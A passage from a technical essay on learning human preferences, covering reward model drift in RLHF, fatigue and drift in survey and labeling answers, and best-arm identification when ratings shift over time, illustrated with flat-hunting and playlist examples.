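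For every state and every time step, their algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of these policies and records where each action leads. States that every policy is very unlikely to reach don't matter, because they can hardly affect the total reward. The resulting data work for any number of later reward functions, including ones that an adversary picks after seeing the data.

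When the reward isn't known in advance, the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the number of states, rather than in proportion to it. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. In an environment with 100 states, preparing for every goal takes on the order of 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one. With very many states, a learner has to describe them by features instead, and the exploration needed depends heavily on the assumptions about those features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that, if only the value of acting optimally is linear in the features, the exploration needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

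*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) adds human judgments to this scheme. Its algorithm, REGIME, first learns how the environment works without human feedback. It then repeatedly selects the two policies whose expected features differ most in the directions that earlier pairs have covered least, and runs both to get two stretches of behaviour. People compare the stretches in a single batch after all the pairs have been run. REGIME uses their answers to estimate the weights of a Bradley–Terry model and compute the best policy.

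The bound on the number of comparisons grows with d²/ε², where ε is the tolerated loss, and doesn't depend on how many policies there are or how complicated the environment is. It also grows with the square of κ, which is one divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at its flattest relevant point. If every comparison is close to a tie, κ is about 4. If one stretch of behaviour can score 3 higher than another, κ is about 22 and the bound is about thirty times higher. This is because each answer gives little information about how much better the better option is when that option nearly always wins.

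Reward-agnostic questions are chosen without knowing the values of the person who will answer them. The same pairs can therefore go to any number of people, provided that each person's values are a weighted sum of the same known features. Each person still has to answer for themselves, so that their own weights can be estimated. Those weights can then be used to judge any later option that the features describe and the comparisons covered.

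### Features that no question covered

All these fallbacks take the list of features, or of states, as given. Suppose a fourth flat has a garden, which no earlier flat had and no question mentioned. If we add a third feature for gardens, every earlier question has a zero for that feature, so the answers would have been the same whether the person loves gardening or hates it.

Suppose two people give the same weights to quiet and nearness, but only the first should take the flat with the garden. Their answers to the old questions follow the same distribution, so any procedure that uses only those answers recommends the garden flat to both with the same probability p. It is wrong about the first person with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p, and at least one of these probabilities must be a half or more. This holds for every design and any number of questions. Fiez and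 colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that the questions span the whole feature space. They can assume this only because the space is fixed beforehand.

The system's response to such a flat depends on whether gardens are on its list of features. Many learners, including those of Degenne and colleagues, add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix A so that they can always invert it. If gardens are on the list, this sets their estimated weight to zero, as though the person had said that gardens don't matter. But the variance factor stays very large, so a system that checks it will detect that it lacks information. If gardens are not on the list, this check gives no warning, because the system records the new flat as (1, 1), just like flat a, and is equally confident about both.

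### Asking about neglected features

The problem is much easier to repair when a feature is on the list but has had too little attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this case with robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug upright and well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot would then learn a misleading weight for the mug's distance from the person.

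The method sorts the features into three groups: those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those that matter but were neglected in the demonstrations, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the second and assumes that the third have weights near zero. It then repeatedly asks the person to choose between two movements, picking the pair with the highest expected information. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the two movements tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on these.

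In simulations with 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features, the corrected starting point gave 13% more reward after five questions than the standard method, which starts from the uncorrected estimates, and 11% more after ten. When only one feature was neglected, directing attention raised the reward at first, but the reward then declined. The answers gave a lot of information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others.

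Merker and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 participants. Each tried all four combinations of a corrected or uncorrected starting point, with or without explanations, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The correction and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But participants didn't clearly prefer them, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

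The experimenters told the participants the robot's goals, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The study therefore measured how well people could pass on goals they had been given, which is probably easier than working out their own. The robot also had the correct sorting of the features in every condition. In the simulations, where it had to work out the sorting itself, it sometimes discarded a good estimate by mistake and started out worse. The method also needs a list of candidate features, so it would help with flat c but not with a garden that nobody had listed.

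### Options that come from optimising the learned reward

An unforeseen option is about as likely to be overrated as underrated. But searching for options with high scores tends to select those whose scores are too high. If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the one with the highest estimate is overrated by 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a thousand options, the average is 3.2. Best-arm identification guards against this by dividing δ among the listed options, but there is no such list when an optimiser can invent new ones.

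RLHF usually works this way. Developers fit the reward model to human comparisons of answers from an early version of the language model, often called the policy, and training soon makes the policy produce answers unlike those that people judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more of the original comparisons doesn't solve this. A reward model simplifies human judgment, and the simplification that best fits the first policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's answers. An assistant that fits a straight line to the value of living near the office would have the same problem, because the slope that fits ordinary flats is wrong for flats next door to the office. So even unlimited comparisons from the first policy don't guarantee that training will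 lead to the best policy.

The proposed remedy is to reweight the old comparisons. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the first policy to produce its two answers. This focuses the reward model on the kind of answer the current policy produces, without new human labels. In summarisation tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, 63% of summaries beat a reference summary with standard training, and 74% did with three rounds of reward modelling. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries.

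Reweighting probably accounts for only part of this gain. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point, so that it kept the policy close to the previous round's version instead. In a comparison with one run per variant, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old comparisons. If people were asked only about quiet, for example, no weighting of their answers would show how much they value nearness.

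Other methods update the reward model on the policy's newest outputs, again without asking people. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's scores to sort the policy's answers into good and bad examples, then trains the reward model on those examples. Such methods can apply old judgments to new answers, but if those answers raise a consideration that nobody has judged, the methods have no way to learn it.

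### Old judges and newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge which of two answers was correct, using answers from older, weaker models. They then tested these judges on answers from newer, stronger models. On competition mathematics, all the judges did worse on the newer models' answers than on the older models', whatever the training method.

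That drop could mean that the judges were out of date, or that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. A better test is to compare a judge trained on old answers with one trained on new answers, using the same new answers to test both. The judge with newer training data was always better, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and it lost little when it judged the older models. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch for two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tried.

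Benchmarks can hide this problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model in training scores only the current policy's answers, so its accuracy on other models' answers may be misleading. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated strongly (0.87) with how well each could pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed model. The scores predicted training results much less well in runs with 17 reward models. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had been trained on a different mix of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy.

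*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result for creative writing, where there is no answer key. Some judges guided a policy better partway through training than when fully trained.

But reward models don't always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key throughout the training of a small language model, on all 25,600 answers in each run. The reward was a probability that the answer was correct. It differed from how often answers were actually correct by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat as the policy changed.

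This shows that a good reward can remain good after the policy changes, at least when correctness is a matter of fact. Most of the evidence on decay comes from similar tasks, or from experiments in which a larger reward model replaces people. Decay is harder to measure for human values, because checking a reward model against them means asking people about the new answers.

### Asking again

In this example, the assistant doesn't need to foresee flat c if it can ask about nearness when c appears. The best way to decide between a and c takes 738 queries, 246 about quiet and 492 about nearness. If the assistant has already asked 30 times about quiet, those questions all count toward the 246. An assistant that can ask again therefore does best to begin with the narrow design and leave nearness until it matters.

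For this to work, the system has to detect that it needs to ask. It can do so when the features are listed, because the variance factor for a − c is infinite without any answers about nearness. If the garden isn't listed as a feature, someone has to point it out first. The system could show the person the flat and ask whether anything else about it matters, but X doesn't include open questions like this, and the theory has no method for using the answer.

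There must also be time to ask before the decision, and the right person has to be available. Someone looking for a flat can usually answer another question, though this takes effort. A robot about to carry a knife past a cat in an unfamiliar kitchen may have to act before anyone can reply. If a system has to choose alone, or the person has agreed to only one session, the first round of questions has to cover the later options too, and the broader designs are worth the extra effort.

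In RLHF, developers can pause training, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and refit the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues mention this option but don't pursue it because it is costly and slow. It also has to be repeated, because the policy's answers start to differ from the ones that were compared as soon as training resumes. The labelers may also be different each time. Even if they are the same, combining the new comparisons with the old ones makes sense only if the labelers' preferences have not changed.

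## Do people's answers stay the same while they are being questioned?

After answering thirty questions about quiet, someone may be tired or bored, or may have realised that quiet matters more to them than they thought. Best-arm identification does not account for such changes, and how much harm that does depends on what has changed.

### Noise, common shifts and moving gaps

Answers can change in three ways. They can become more or less noisy while the person's values stay the same. All the ratings can rise or fall together (a common shift). The gaps between options can also change, so that one option rises relative to another. Each kind of change requires a different remedy.

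If a person's answers become noisier during questioning and the assistant doesn't know this, it will be overconfident and stop too early. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the assistant can use 25 questions about quiet to estimate flat a's lead of 0.5 over flat b to within 0.49. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 halfway through, the correct margin is 0.62, which is too wide to show that flat a is ahead. The estimate is still right on average, so the assistant can restore the original margin by asking about 41 questions in total. It could also keep its sessions short or give the later answers less weight.

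When the person compares options instead of rating them, the Bradley–Terry model represents noise with a scale factor α, which multiplies the difference between the two options' scores. A lower α means noisier answers. If option i scores 1 higher than option j, lowering α from 1 to 0.33 reduces the chance that the person picks i from 73% to 58%. Comparisons can't show whether the person has become careless or all the gaps between scores have shrunk in the same proportion, because both affect the answers in the same way. This doesn't matter for finding the best option, which is the same in either case.

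A shift that affects all options equally is a bigger problem for ratings than for comparisons, because its effect on ratings depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the assistant collects ten ratings of flat a and then ten of flat b, but the person gets irritated halfway through and rates everything half a point lower from then on. Flat a then seems to lead by 1.0 instead of 0.5. If the assistant had started with flat b, the lead would have disappeared. Collecting more ratings in each block wouldn't help, but alternating between the flats would, because the low ratings would be split between them. Comparisons also solve the problem, because they depend only on the difference between the flats.

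None of this helps if the differences in value between the flats change during the questioning. Flat c, noisy but very near work, was worth 1.2 to this person, and flat a was worth 0.9. Suppose the assistant asks its questions over two evenings, and after a sleepless night between them the weight the person gives to quiet rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Flat a is now worth 1.3 and is the better choice. But the average answer about quiet is 0.7, so the assistant values flat a at 1.1 and recommends flat c. Doubling the number of questions on both evenings would only make it more confident in the wrong flat. It has to give the first evening's answers less weight, as algorithms designed for rewards that change over time do.

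### Fifty comics in two orders

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's ratings are stationary in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. They recruited American crowd workers and treated five comic series as the arms of a bandit, each representing a genre: family, office, gag, conservative politics and liberal politics. In less than half an hour, each participant read 50 comics, rated every one from 1 to 9 for enjoyment, and answered simple attention checks, such as how many characters a comic showed. Of the 360 people who finished, Liu and colleagues kept the 316 who passed the checks.

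Most of these people chose their own comics or got them from a bandit algorithm. The test of stationarity used two other groups. One group, of 40 people, rotated through the five genres, one comic at a time. The other, of 38, read all ten comics of one genre before starting the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, in the same order within each genre. If each genre had a fixed distribution of ratings, the two groups should have given it about the same average rating.

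The table shows how much higher the average rating was in rotation than in blocks for everyone, for people who read comics daily, and for people who read them less often.

| Genre | All readers | Daily readers | Less frequent readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
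| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.59 | 0.94 |

For all readers combined, Liu and colleagues report that the first three differences are statistically significant. Rotation raised the ratings of liberal cartoons by 0.57 points and those of office comics by 0.05, so the order changed the apparent gap between these two genres by about half a point. This suggests that the order affected the gaps between genres as well as the overall level of the ratings, although Liu and colleagues tested each genre separately and did not test the gaps.

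The averages also combine opposite effects. Daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated every genre higher in rotation. The office comics seem stable only because these effects nearly cancel. Among daily readers, the difference between blocks and rotation is similar for all five genres, as it would be if every rating had shifted by the same amount. Among less frequent readers, it ranges from 0.55 to 1.48, so the gaps between genres seem to have changed too.

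Boredom alone could make the differences vary by genre, but it would not explain why they average 0.94 for the less frequent readers. If every rating fell steadily during the session, whatever the genre, rotation would lower the ratings of all genres about equally, while blocks would lower the first genre's least and the last genre's most. The differences would then vary by genre even if the gaps between genres at any one moment stayed the same. But the five differences would average about zero, because both groups went through the same 50 positions. Unless the 0.94 average is due to chance, these readers' enjoyment of a comic depended on which comics they had just read.

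Chance could more easily explain these differences than the reported significance levels suggest. The confidence intervals come from resampling single ratings, which treats ten ratings from one reader as equally informative as one rating from each of ten readers. But some people rate everything more generously than others. The paper gives 95% ranges for the total of a reader's 50 ratings of 216 to 417 in rotation and 201 to 427 in blocks. With about 40 readers in each group, this spread alone gives the difference in average ratings a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The overall difference of 0.30 is only slightly more than one standard error. By the same calculation, the difference of 0.94 for the less frequent readers is almost three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. A direct test of the gaps between genres would probably have been more sensitive, because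 comparing a reader's ratings of two genres cancels out that reader's generosity.

Liu and colleagues suggest that less frequent readers may want variety while they explore their tastes, or may tire of a series at a different rate. They also note that all the differences are under 1.5 points on a nine-point scale, that comics within a series vary, and that people rarely read 50 comics in a row, which could be boring in itself. The study had no group that read the comics in random order. But an unnaturally repetitive session is a fairly realistic test for an assistant that asks about the same thing thirty times.

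### Do people get tired?

Economists have long looked for fatigue in choice experiments, surveys in which each person repeatedly chooses between options that differ in several attributes. The usual model, Bradley–Terry with features or its extension to more than two options, estimates a weight for each attribute. Dividing one weight by another cancels α, so researchers can separate a change in noise, which scales all the weights equally, from a change in the trade-offs, which can reorder the options.

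Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, found strong fatigue in a Dutch railway survey in which 234 people chose between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. By the twelfth and thirteenth choices, α had fallen to a third of its value at the second and third. Near a tie, the information in an answer is proportional to α², so these late answers carried about a ninth as much information as the early ones. But allowing for fatigue hardly changed the estimated trade-offs. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders without the allowance and 11.24 with it.

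The journal version, published in 1994, became a standard argument for keeping surveys short. But part of the effect may have come from the software, which stopped once it could infer a person's full ranking of nine services, usually after about 13 of the 36 possible pairs. It must have skipped pairs whose outcome it could already infer, so the last pairs were probably close calls for that person. In a model that gives everyone the same weights, close calls can look like careless answers.

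Daly later helped to re-examine the question. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analysed five surveys on travel choices, with more than 7,000 people in four countries. The order of the questions was random for each person, which prevents hard questions from piling up at the end. They found no general fall in α, and in some samples it rose. However, in eight of the nine samples, a model with separate weights for each position in the sequence fitted better than one in which only α changed. Trade-offs therefore varied during the survey by more than changing noise could explain, mostly without a clear direction. (The test treats one person's choices as independent, so it may exaggerate this.)

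Whether a survey is done by mail or online may matter too. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed people about high-speed internet service. Those who replied by mail answered consistently throughout, while the quality of the online answers declined.

Three more recent online surveys give mixed results. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* (2014), Bansback, Hole and colleagues asked people in Britain to choose between two states of health, each lasting a given number of years. In *Valuing informal carers’ quality of life using best-worst scaling* (2021), Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues showed Finnish adults eight descriptions of a carer's life and asked them to pick the two best and two worst aspects of each. In *Balancing the rota* (2026), Dall’Ora, Barker and colleagues asked British nurses to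 choose between shift patterns.

| Study | People | Questions each | Change in noise | Change in trade-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley and Daly | 234 | about 13 | about three times as high by the twelfth | hardly any |
| Hess and colleagues | over 7,000 | up to 16 | no general increase | some, mostly without direction |
| Bansback and colleagues | 1,799 | 15 | 15% higher in the last third | very small |
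| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,005 | 8, with four choices in each | 6% lower in the second half | not tested |
| Dall’Ora and colleagues | 1,449 | 12 | not measured separately | dislike of losing weekends grew |

The increase in noise that Bansback and colleagues found is modest. Near a tie, about four late answers carry as much information as three early ones. Bansback and colleagues narrowly rejected the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same, but the values they estimated from the first and last thirds of the survey had a correlation of 0.985 across 3,125 health states. This suggests that the overall scale, which runs from full health to states that people consider worse than death, was fairly stable. It is weaker evidence about close rivals, which are what make best-arm identification difficult, because they can change places without much effect on the correlation.

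The nurses' dislike of having no whole weekends off grew during the survey, while their views on night work and pay stayed comparatively stable. This would be a moving gap, since a rota with free weekends would gain on one with better pay. But the evidence is weak, because a model with separate trends for the main attributes fitted slightly worse than one with a single trend, after a penalty for extra parameters. Dall'Ora and colleagues also can't tell whether the nurses were getting tired, becoming clearer about what they wanted or answering strategically.

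These surveys probably understate fatigue, because the people who tire most are the most likely to rush or drop out. Bansback and colleagues excluded 396 respondents who finished in under three minutes, and Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who spent less than four and a half minutes on the choices. The surveys are also short, with eight to sixteen questions. That is about half as many as the simple procedure needs to choose between flats a and b, and far fewer than the 1,000 queries in the tuned driving experiment. Hess and colleagues cite one study with 96 questions, in which the answers became more consistent up to a point and then less consistent.

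### How practice can offset tiredness

Practice can make answers less noisy, while tiredness can make them noisier. Suppose someone's answers become less noisy over the first half of a survey as they get used to the questions, then noisier by the same amount over the second half as they tire. A researcher who compares the noise in the two halves will find no difference, even though the answers in the middle were less noisy than those at either end.

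*Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of learning. One is learning how the questions work, such as what the attributes mean and how to read the layout, and it mainly reduces errors. In one of the Danish samples that Hess and colleagues analysed, people chose the left-hand option so often in the first question that travel time had no significant effect on their choices. The habit weakened quickly after that. An assistant could deal with such errors by starting with a few practice questions and ignoring the answers.

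People also learn what they want as they answer. Someone who has never had to weigh quiet against a short commute may start with a rough idea and revise it after a few choices. This learning changes the gaps between options, so later answers may be the better guide even if they are noisier. In *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of beef labels, Lagerkvist, Hess and Johansson (2017) cite evidence that people rely heavily on brand or country of origin in the first question and draw finer distinctions later. An assistant that gave late answers less weight because it expected people to be tired would then discount the more considered ones.

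Averages can also hide differences between people, as they did with the comics. Campbell and colleagues asked people in Ireland about protecting rare fish and fitted a model that let each person follow a different pattern. About two-thirds had preferences and noise that were stable throughout. Most of the others showed signs of both learning early and tiring late. A survey can still estimate a population's average weights fairly well, but the guarantee of best-arm identification covers each person separately. If the changes are large enough to alter the choice, a third of people is far more than a δ of 0.05 allows for.

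### From one sitting to weeks and years

A survey that people complete in one sitting can't reveal slower changes. Such changes matter less when an assistant asks its questions and decides on the same evening, but labelers may work for weeks, and developers may use their answers for much longer.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The main work took about ten weeks. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that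 the students were labeling on autopilot.

The runs are weak evidence by themselves, because a random sequence with the same share of each label as the finished corpus would have runs of about 1.6. The fall in agreement is much larger. When all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was 0.98, and when they did so more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Their standards may have drifted from day to day. But the widely spaced labels came mostly from the later batches, when the students also had exams and deadlines, so carelessness could also explain the fall. Students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side, which could have raised their agreement.

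A better test for drift is to ask the same labeler the same question again, but one repetition isn't enough to distinguish drift from random error. A labeler who gives yes-or-no judgments and makes a random error in one out of ten will contradict about 18% of their earlier answers, even if their views never change.

Comparing agreement between two answers to the same question at different intervals helps separate noise from changes in the labeler's views. With noise alone, the answers agree 82% of the time, whether the interval is a month or a year. If the labeler also reverses their view on 2% of the questions each month, agreement is 81% after one month and 70% after twelve. Detecting this drift after one month would take thousands of repeated questions, although by the end of the year the labeler would hold the opposite view on almost a fifth of the questions.

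If a question is asked again after a short interval, people may simply repeat the answer they remember. The comics test suggests that they often remember the item better than their answer. Straight after the session, participants were right at least 90% of the time about whether they had read a given comic. They were right only 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the group, about whether they had rated a comic 5 or higher, even though the average rating was above 6 and "yes" was probably the right answer in most cases.

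Repeated ratings also have to be compared in pairs, to see whether the gap between two items' ratings has changed. A labeler who becomes stricter about everything will contradict many old ratings but may still rank the items in the same order. This kind of shift is common, and it is harmless if the developers use only the rankings. A change in moral or political views is more likely to change the gaps. Someone who comes to object to eating meat, for example, will rate meat dishes lower relative to everything else. Opinion polls can track such changes in a population, but unless they return to the same people, they can't show how many individuals changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel and new people replace old ones.

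Developers who add new comparisons to an old dataset can check whether answers have changed by asking the same labelers some of the old questions again. The labelers need to be the same because a difference between people could otherwise look like a change over time. If they contradict their old answers no more often than they contradict answers from a few days earlier, pooling the old and new data is reasonable. If they contradict their old answers more often, and mostly in the same direction, collecting more comparisons won't make the old ones valid again.

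## Can the best option still be identified when answers drift?

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two playlists, a and b, for someone's long drive. It plays songs from each and asks the person to rate them. Songs from b are 0.3 points better on average, but the person is getting tired, so each rating is 0.02 points lower than it would have been one query earlier. The assistant plays 25 songs from a and then 25 from b. On average, a song from b comes 25 queries later than a song from a, so tiredness lowers its rating by 0.5 points more, and a appears better by 0.2 points.

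Asking more questions in this order makes the mistake more likely. With 100 songs from each playlist, the random error in each average is half as large, but b now loses 2 points to tiredness.

Alternating between the playlists, as in the last section, reduces the bias to 0.02, and b correctly appears ahead, by 0.28. Repeating the order a, b, b, a completely removes the effect of a steady decline, because both playlists then have the same average position. Asking which of two songs was better works even if the decline isn't steady.

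All this assumes that b's lead stays the same as the ratings fall. If the lead changes, we first have to decide what "best" means.

### Why the usual algorithm fails

Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means*, study common shifts in a very general form. The average rating of option i at time t is

μₜ,ᵢ = Bₜ − Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the fixed gap between option i and the best option. The learner never sees the shift Bₜ, which can change in any way from one query to the next and can even depend on earlier questions and answers. The only restriction is that all the averages stay between −U and U, for some U that the learner knows. Zierahn and colleagues have websites in mind, where sales rise and fall with the time of day and day of the week, but the model also fits a person whose mood shifts every rating by the same amount.

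In this model, any fixed rule for choosing the next question can fail. Suppose the assistant always asks about a in the morning and b in the evening, and the person is 0.3 points more generous in the morning. The two playlists then get the same average rating, and no number of questions will reveal that b is better. Letting earlier answers determine the next question doesn't help, because some pattern of shifts will still cancel the gaps. The assistant therefore has to choose its questions at random, so that the shifts can't be matched to its choices in advance.

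The standard algorithm for the fixed-confidence setting is Track-and-Stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann published in 2016. It estimates the average of each option, computes the mix of questions that would be best if those estimates were right, and follows that mix. Jedra and Proutiere's algorithm extends this approach to linear bandits. Track-and-Stop decides when to stop with a likelihood-ratio test. For each pair of options a and b, the test compares how probable the answers are under the best-fitting explanation in which a is better and under the best-fitting one in which b is better. The algorithm stops when one option has a large enough advantage over every other.

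Zierahn and colleagues show that this test fails whether or not it accounts for shifts. Suppose it ignores them, and both the noise and the shifts are random with variance 1. The ratings then have variance 2, but the test assumes 1, so it counts some chance differences as evidence. In a simplified version of the test, this raises the error rate from δ to √δ, for example from 5% to 22%.

Suppose the test allows for a different shift at every query. Because each query produces only one rating, some shift can explain that rating perfectly whichever option is better. Both possibilities always fit the ratings equally well, so the evidence stays at zero and the algorithm never stops.

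### Random questions and weighted answers

Choosing at random is not enough if the probabilities change during the session. Suppose songs from playlist a would average 7.7 on the first evening and songs from playlist b 8.0. On the second evening the person is in a worse mood, and both averages are 3 points lower. The assistant asks 20 questions each evening. It divides them equally on the first evening. Because b looks better, it asks about b 18 times and a only twice on the second. Over both evenings, the average rating is 7.2 for a and 6.1 for b. Playlist b was better on each evening, but a appears far ahead because most of b's ratings come from the bad evening.

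This is an example of Simpson's paradox. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (Xiong, Jain and colleagues, 2023) mentions the paradox as a danger of adaptive experiments. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which divides each rating by the probability that the assistant would ask that question. On the first evening, both probabilities were 0.5, so every rating counts twice. On the second evening, the assistant asked about a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9, so each rating of a counts ten times and each rating of b about 1.1 times. Adding up the weighted ratings and dividing by the 40 queries gives 6.2 for a and 6.5 for b, which restores the true difference of 0.3.

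The algorithm that Zierahn and colleagues propose, Importance Weights for Shifting Means (ISM), estimates b's lead over a in this way:

lead = (1/n) · Σₜ rₜ · ( 1[b asked] / pₜ,b − 1[a asked] / pₜ,a )

The terms 1[b asked] and 1[a asked] are 1 if the assistant asked about that option at time t and 0 otherwise, and pₜ,b and pₜ,a are the probabilities of asking about each. Averaged over the random choice, each query contributes the mean rating of b minus the mean rating of a at that moment, so the shift cancels. ISM uses these estimates to decide how often to ask about each option. For some queries, it instead chooses evenly among all the options, and it does this less often as the session goes on.

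To decide when to stop, ISM keeps a running score of the evidence that one option is better than another. E raised to this score starts at 1 and, if the option is not better, does not grow on average, whatever the shifts are. A gambler who starts with one pound and plays a game with no advantage has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty pounds, and the same reasoning limits the chance that the score ever gets high by luck. With K options, ISM stops when one option's score against every rival reaches log((K − 1)/δ), which makes it delta-correct however long it runs.

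### What U costs on a rating scale

Importance weighting gives the right estimate on average, but the estimate from a single answer can be far off. Suppose the assistant chooses each playlist with probability ½, and the person would rate a song from a at 7.7 and one from b at 8.0. A rating of b then contributes +16.0 to the estimate and a rating of a contributes −15.4. These average to 0.3, but each is about fifty times as large as the difference it is meant to measure. Subtracting 5, the middle of a scale from 1 to 9, from each rating reduces the contributions to +6.0 and −5.4, which are still large compared with 0.3.

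This is why the number of queries depends on U, the largest distance of an average rating from zero, as well as on the noise σ. For small δ, Zierahn and colleagues prove that ISM needs at most about

4(σ² + U²) · (1/Δ₂² + Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²) · log(1/δ)

queries, where Δ₂ is the gap to the runner-up and the sum covers every option except the best. This is at most of the order of K(σ² + U²)/Δ₂² for a given δ. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every delta-correct procedure, using random shifts that hide the gaps as well as possible. When the gaps are small compared with U, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most 20. If there were no limit on the averages, no procedure could guarantee a finite number of queries.

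Subtracting 5 from each rating on a scale of 1 to 9 makes U equal to 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, σ² + U² is 17, compared with 1 when there are no shifts to guard against. For the two playlists and δ = 0.05, this raises the upper bound from 266 queries to about 4,500. The lower bound rises only by a factor of 2.5, so there may be a procedure that needs far fewer queries.

The assistant also needs fewer questions if the person's average ratings stay within part of the scale. If they are always between 6 and 8, the assistant can subtract 7 from each rating and set U to 1, which makes σ² + U² equal to 2. But it has to know this range in advance, because the guarantee doesn't hold if U is too small.

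Zierahn and colleagues tested ISM on four simulated options with yes-or-no rewards, gaps of 0.05 to 0.10, and a new random shift at every query. With δ = 0.1, ISM needed about 28,800 queries on average. Track-and-Stop needed about 4,000 on a problem with the same gaps but no shifts. The predicted number for ISM was only 11,434, because the formula is accurate only when δ is extremely small. Even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ISM needed over 20% more queries than predicted.

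Zierahn and colleagues could have reduced the upper bound in this experiment by 60% by subtracting ½ from every reward. They set U to 1 because the average rewards were between 0 and 1. After the subtraction, they could have set U to ½.

### Cheaper protection for a single person

Direct comparisons avoid most of this problem. Near a tie, one Bradley–Terry comparison gives about as much information about b's lead as one rating with a standard deviation of 1, if the assistant divides the ratings equally between the two options. This assumes that a one-point lead on the rating scale is also a lead of one in the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons also need no weighting, while importance-weighted ratings on the nine-point scale can have 17 times as much variance. An assistant that can ask for comparisons therefore has little reason to use ISM.

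If only ratings are available, the assistant can ask about a and b in adjacent queries, toss a coin to decide which comes first, and average the differences between their ratings over repeated pairs. Only a change in mood between the two queries can then affect the result, and the coin toss makes that change as likely to favour a as b. For the tired driver the change is 0.02 points, so it adds almost no noise to the comparison.

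Randomised pairs don't protect against the worst shifts that Zierahn and colleagues allow. Once the assistant has asked about a, the next question must be about b, and the shift could depend on that. But a person's mood rarely swings from one end of the scale to the other between two songs. ISM needs so many questions mostly because it guards against changes that sudden.

More realistically, the gaps may vary. Someone in a very good mood may give both playlists 9 out of 9, and the scale then leaves no room for a gap. The comics experiment in the last section also suggested that the order of questions can change some gaps. ISM is still safe if the same option is best at every query, even if its lead grows and shrinks, because the proof of safety works one query at a time and doesn't require constant gaps. But the upper bound on the number of queries does require them, so ISM might run for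 a very long time.

### Answers that become more reliable

Sometimes only the noise changes and the best option stays the same. In *Fixed-Confidence Best Arm Identification with Decreasing Variance*, Roychowdhury, Reddy and colleagues (2025) consider reviewers who judge a product more accurately the longer they use it. Each product's average rating is constant, but the variance at time t is σ²/t. Early answers are therefore less informative, and the researcher must decide how long to wait before asking.

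Their cost is the total time plus c for each rating. If the learner knows the gap Δ between the two best products, it should wait for

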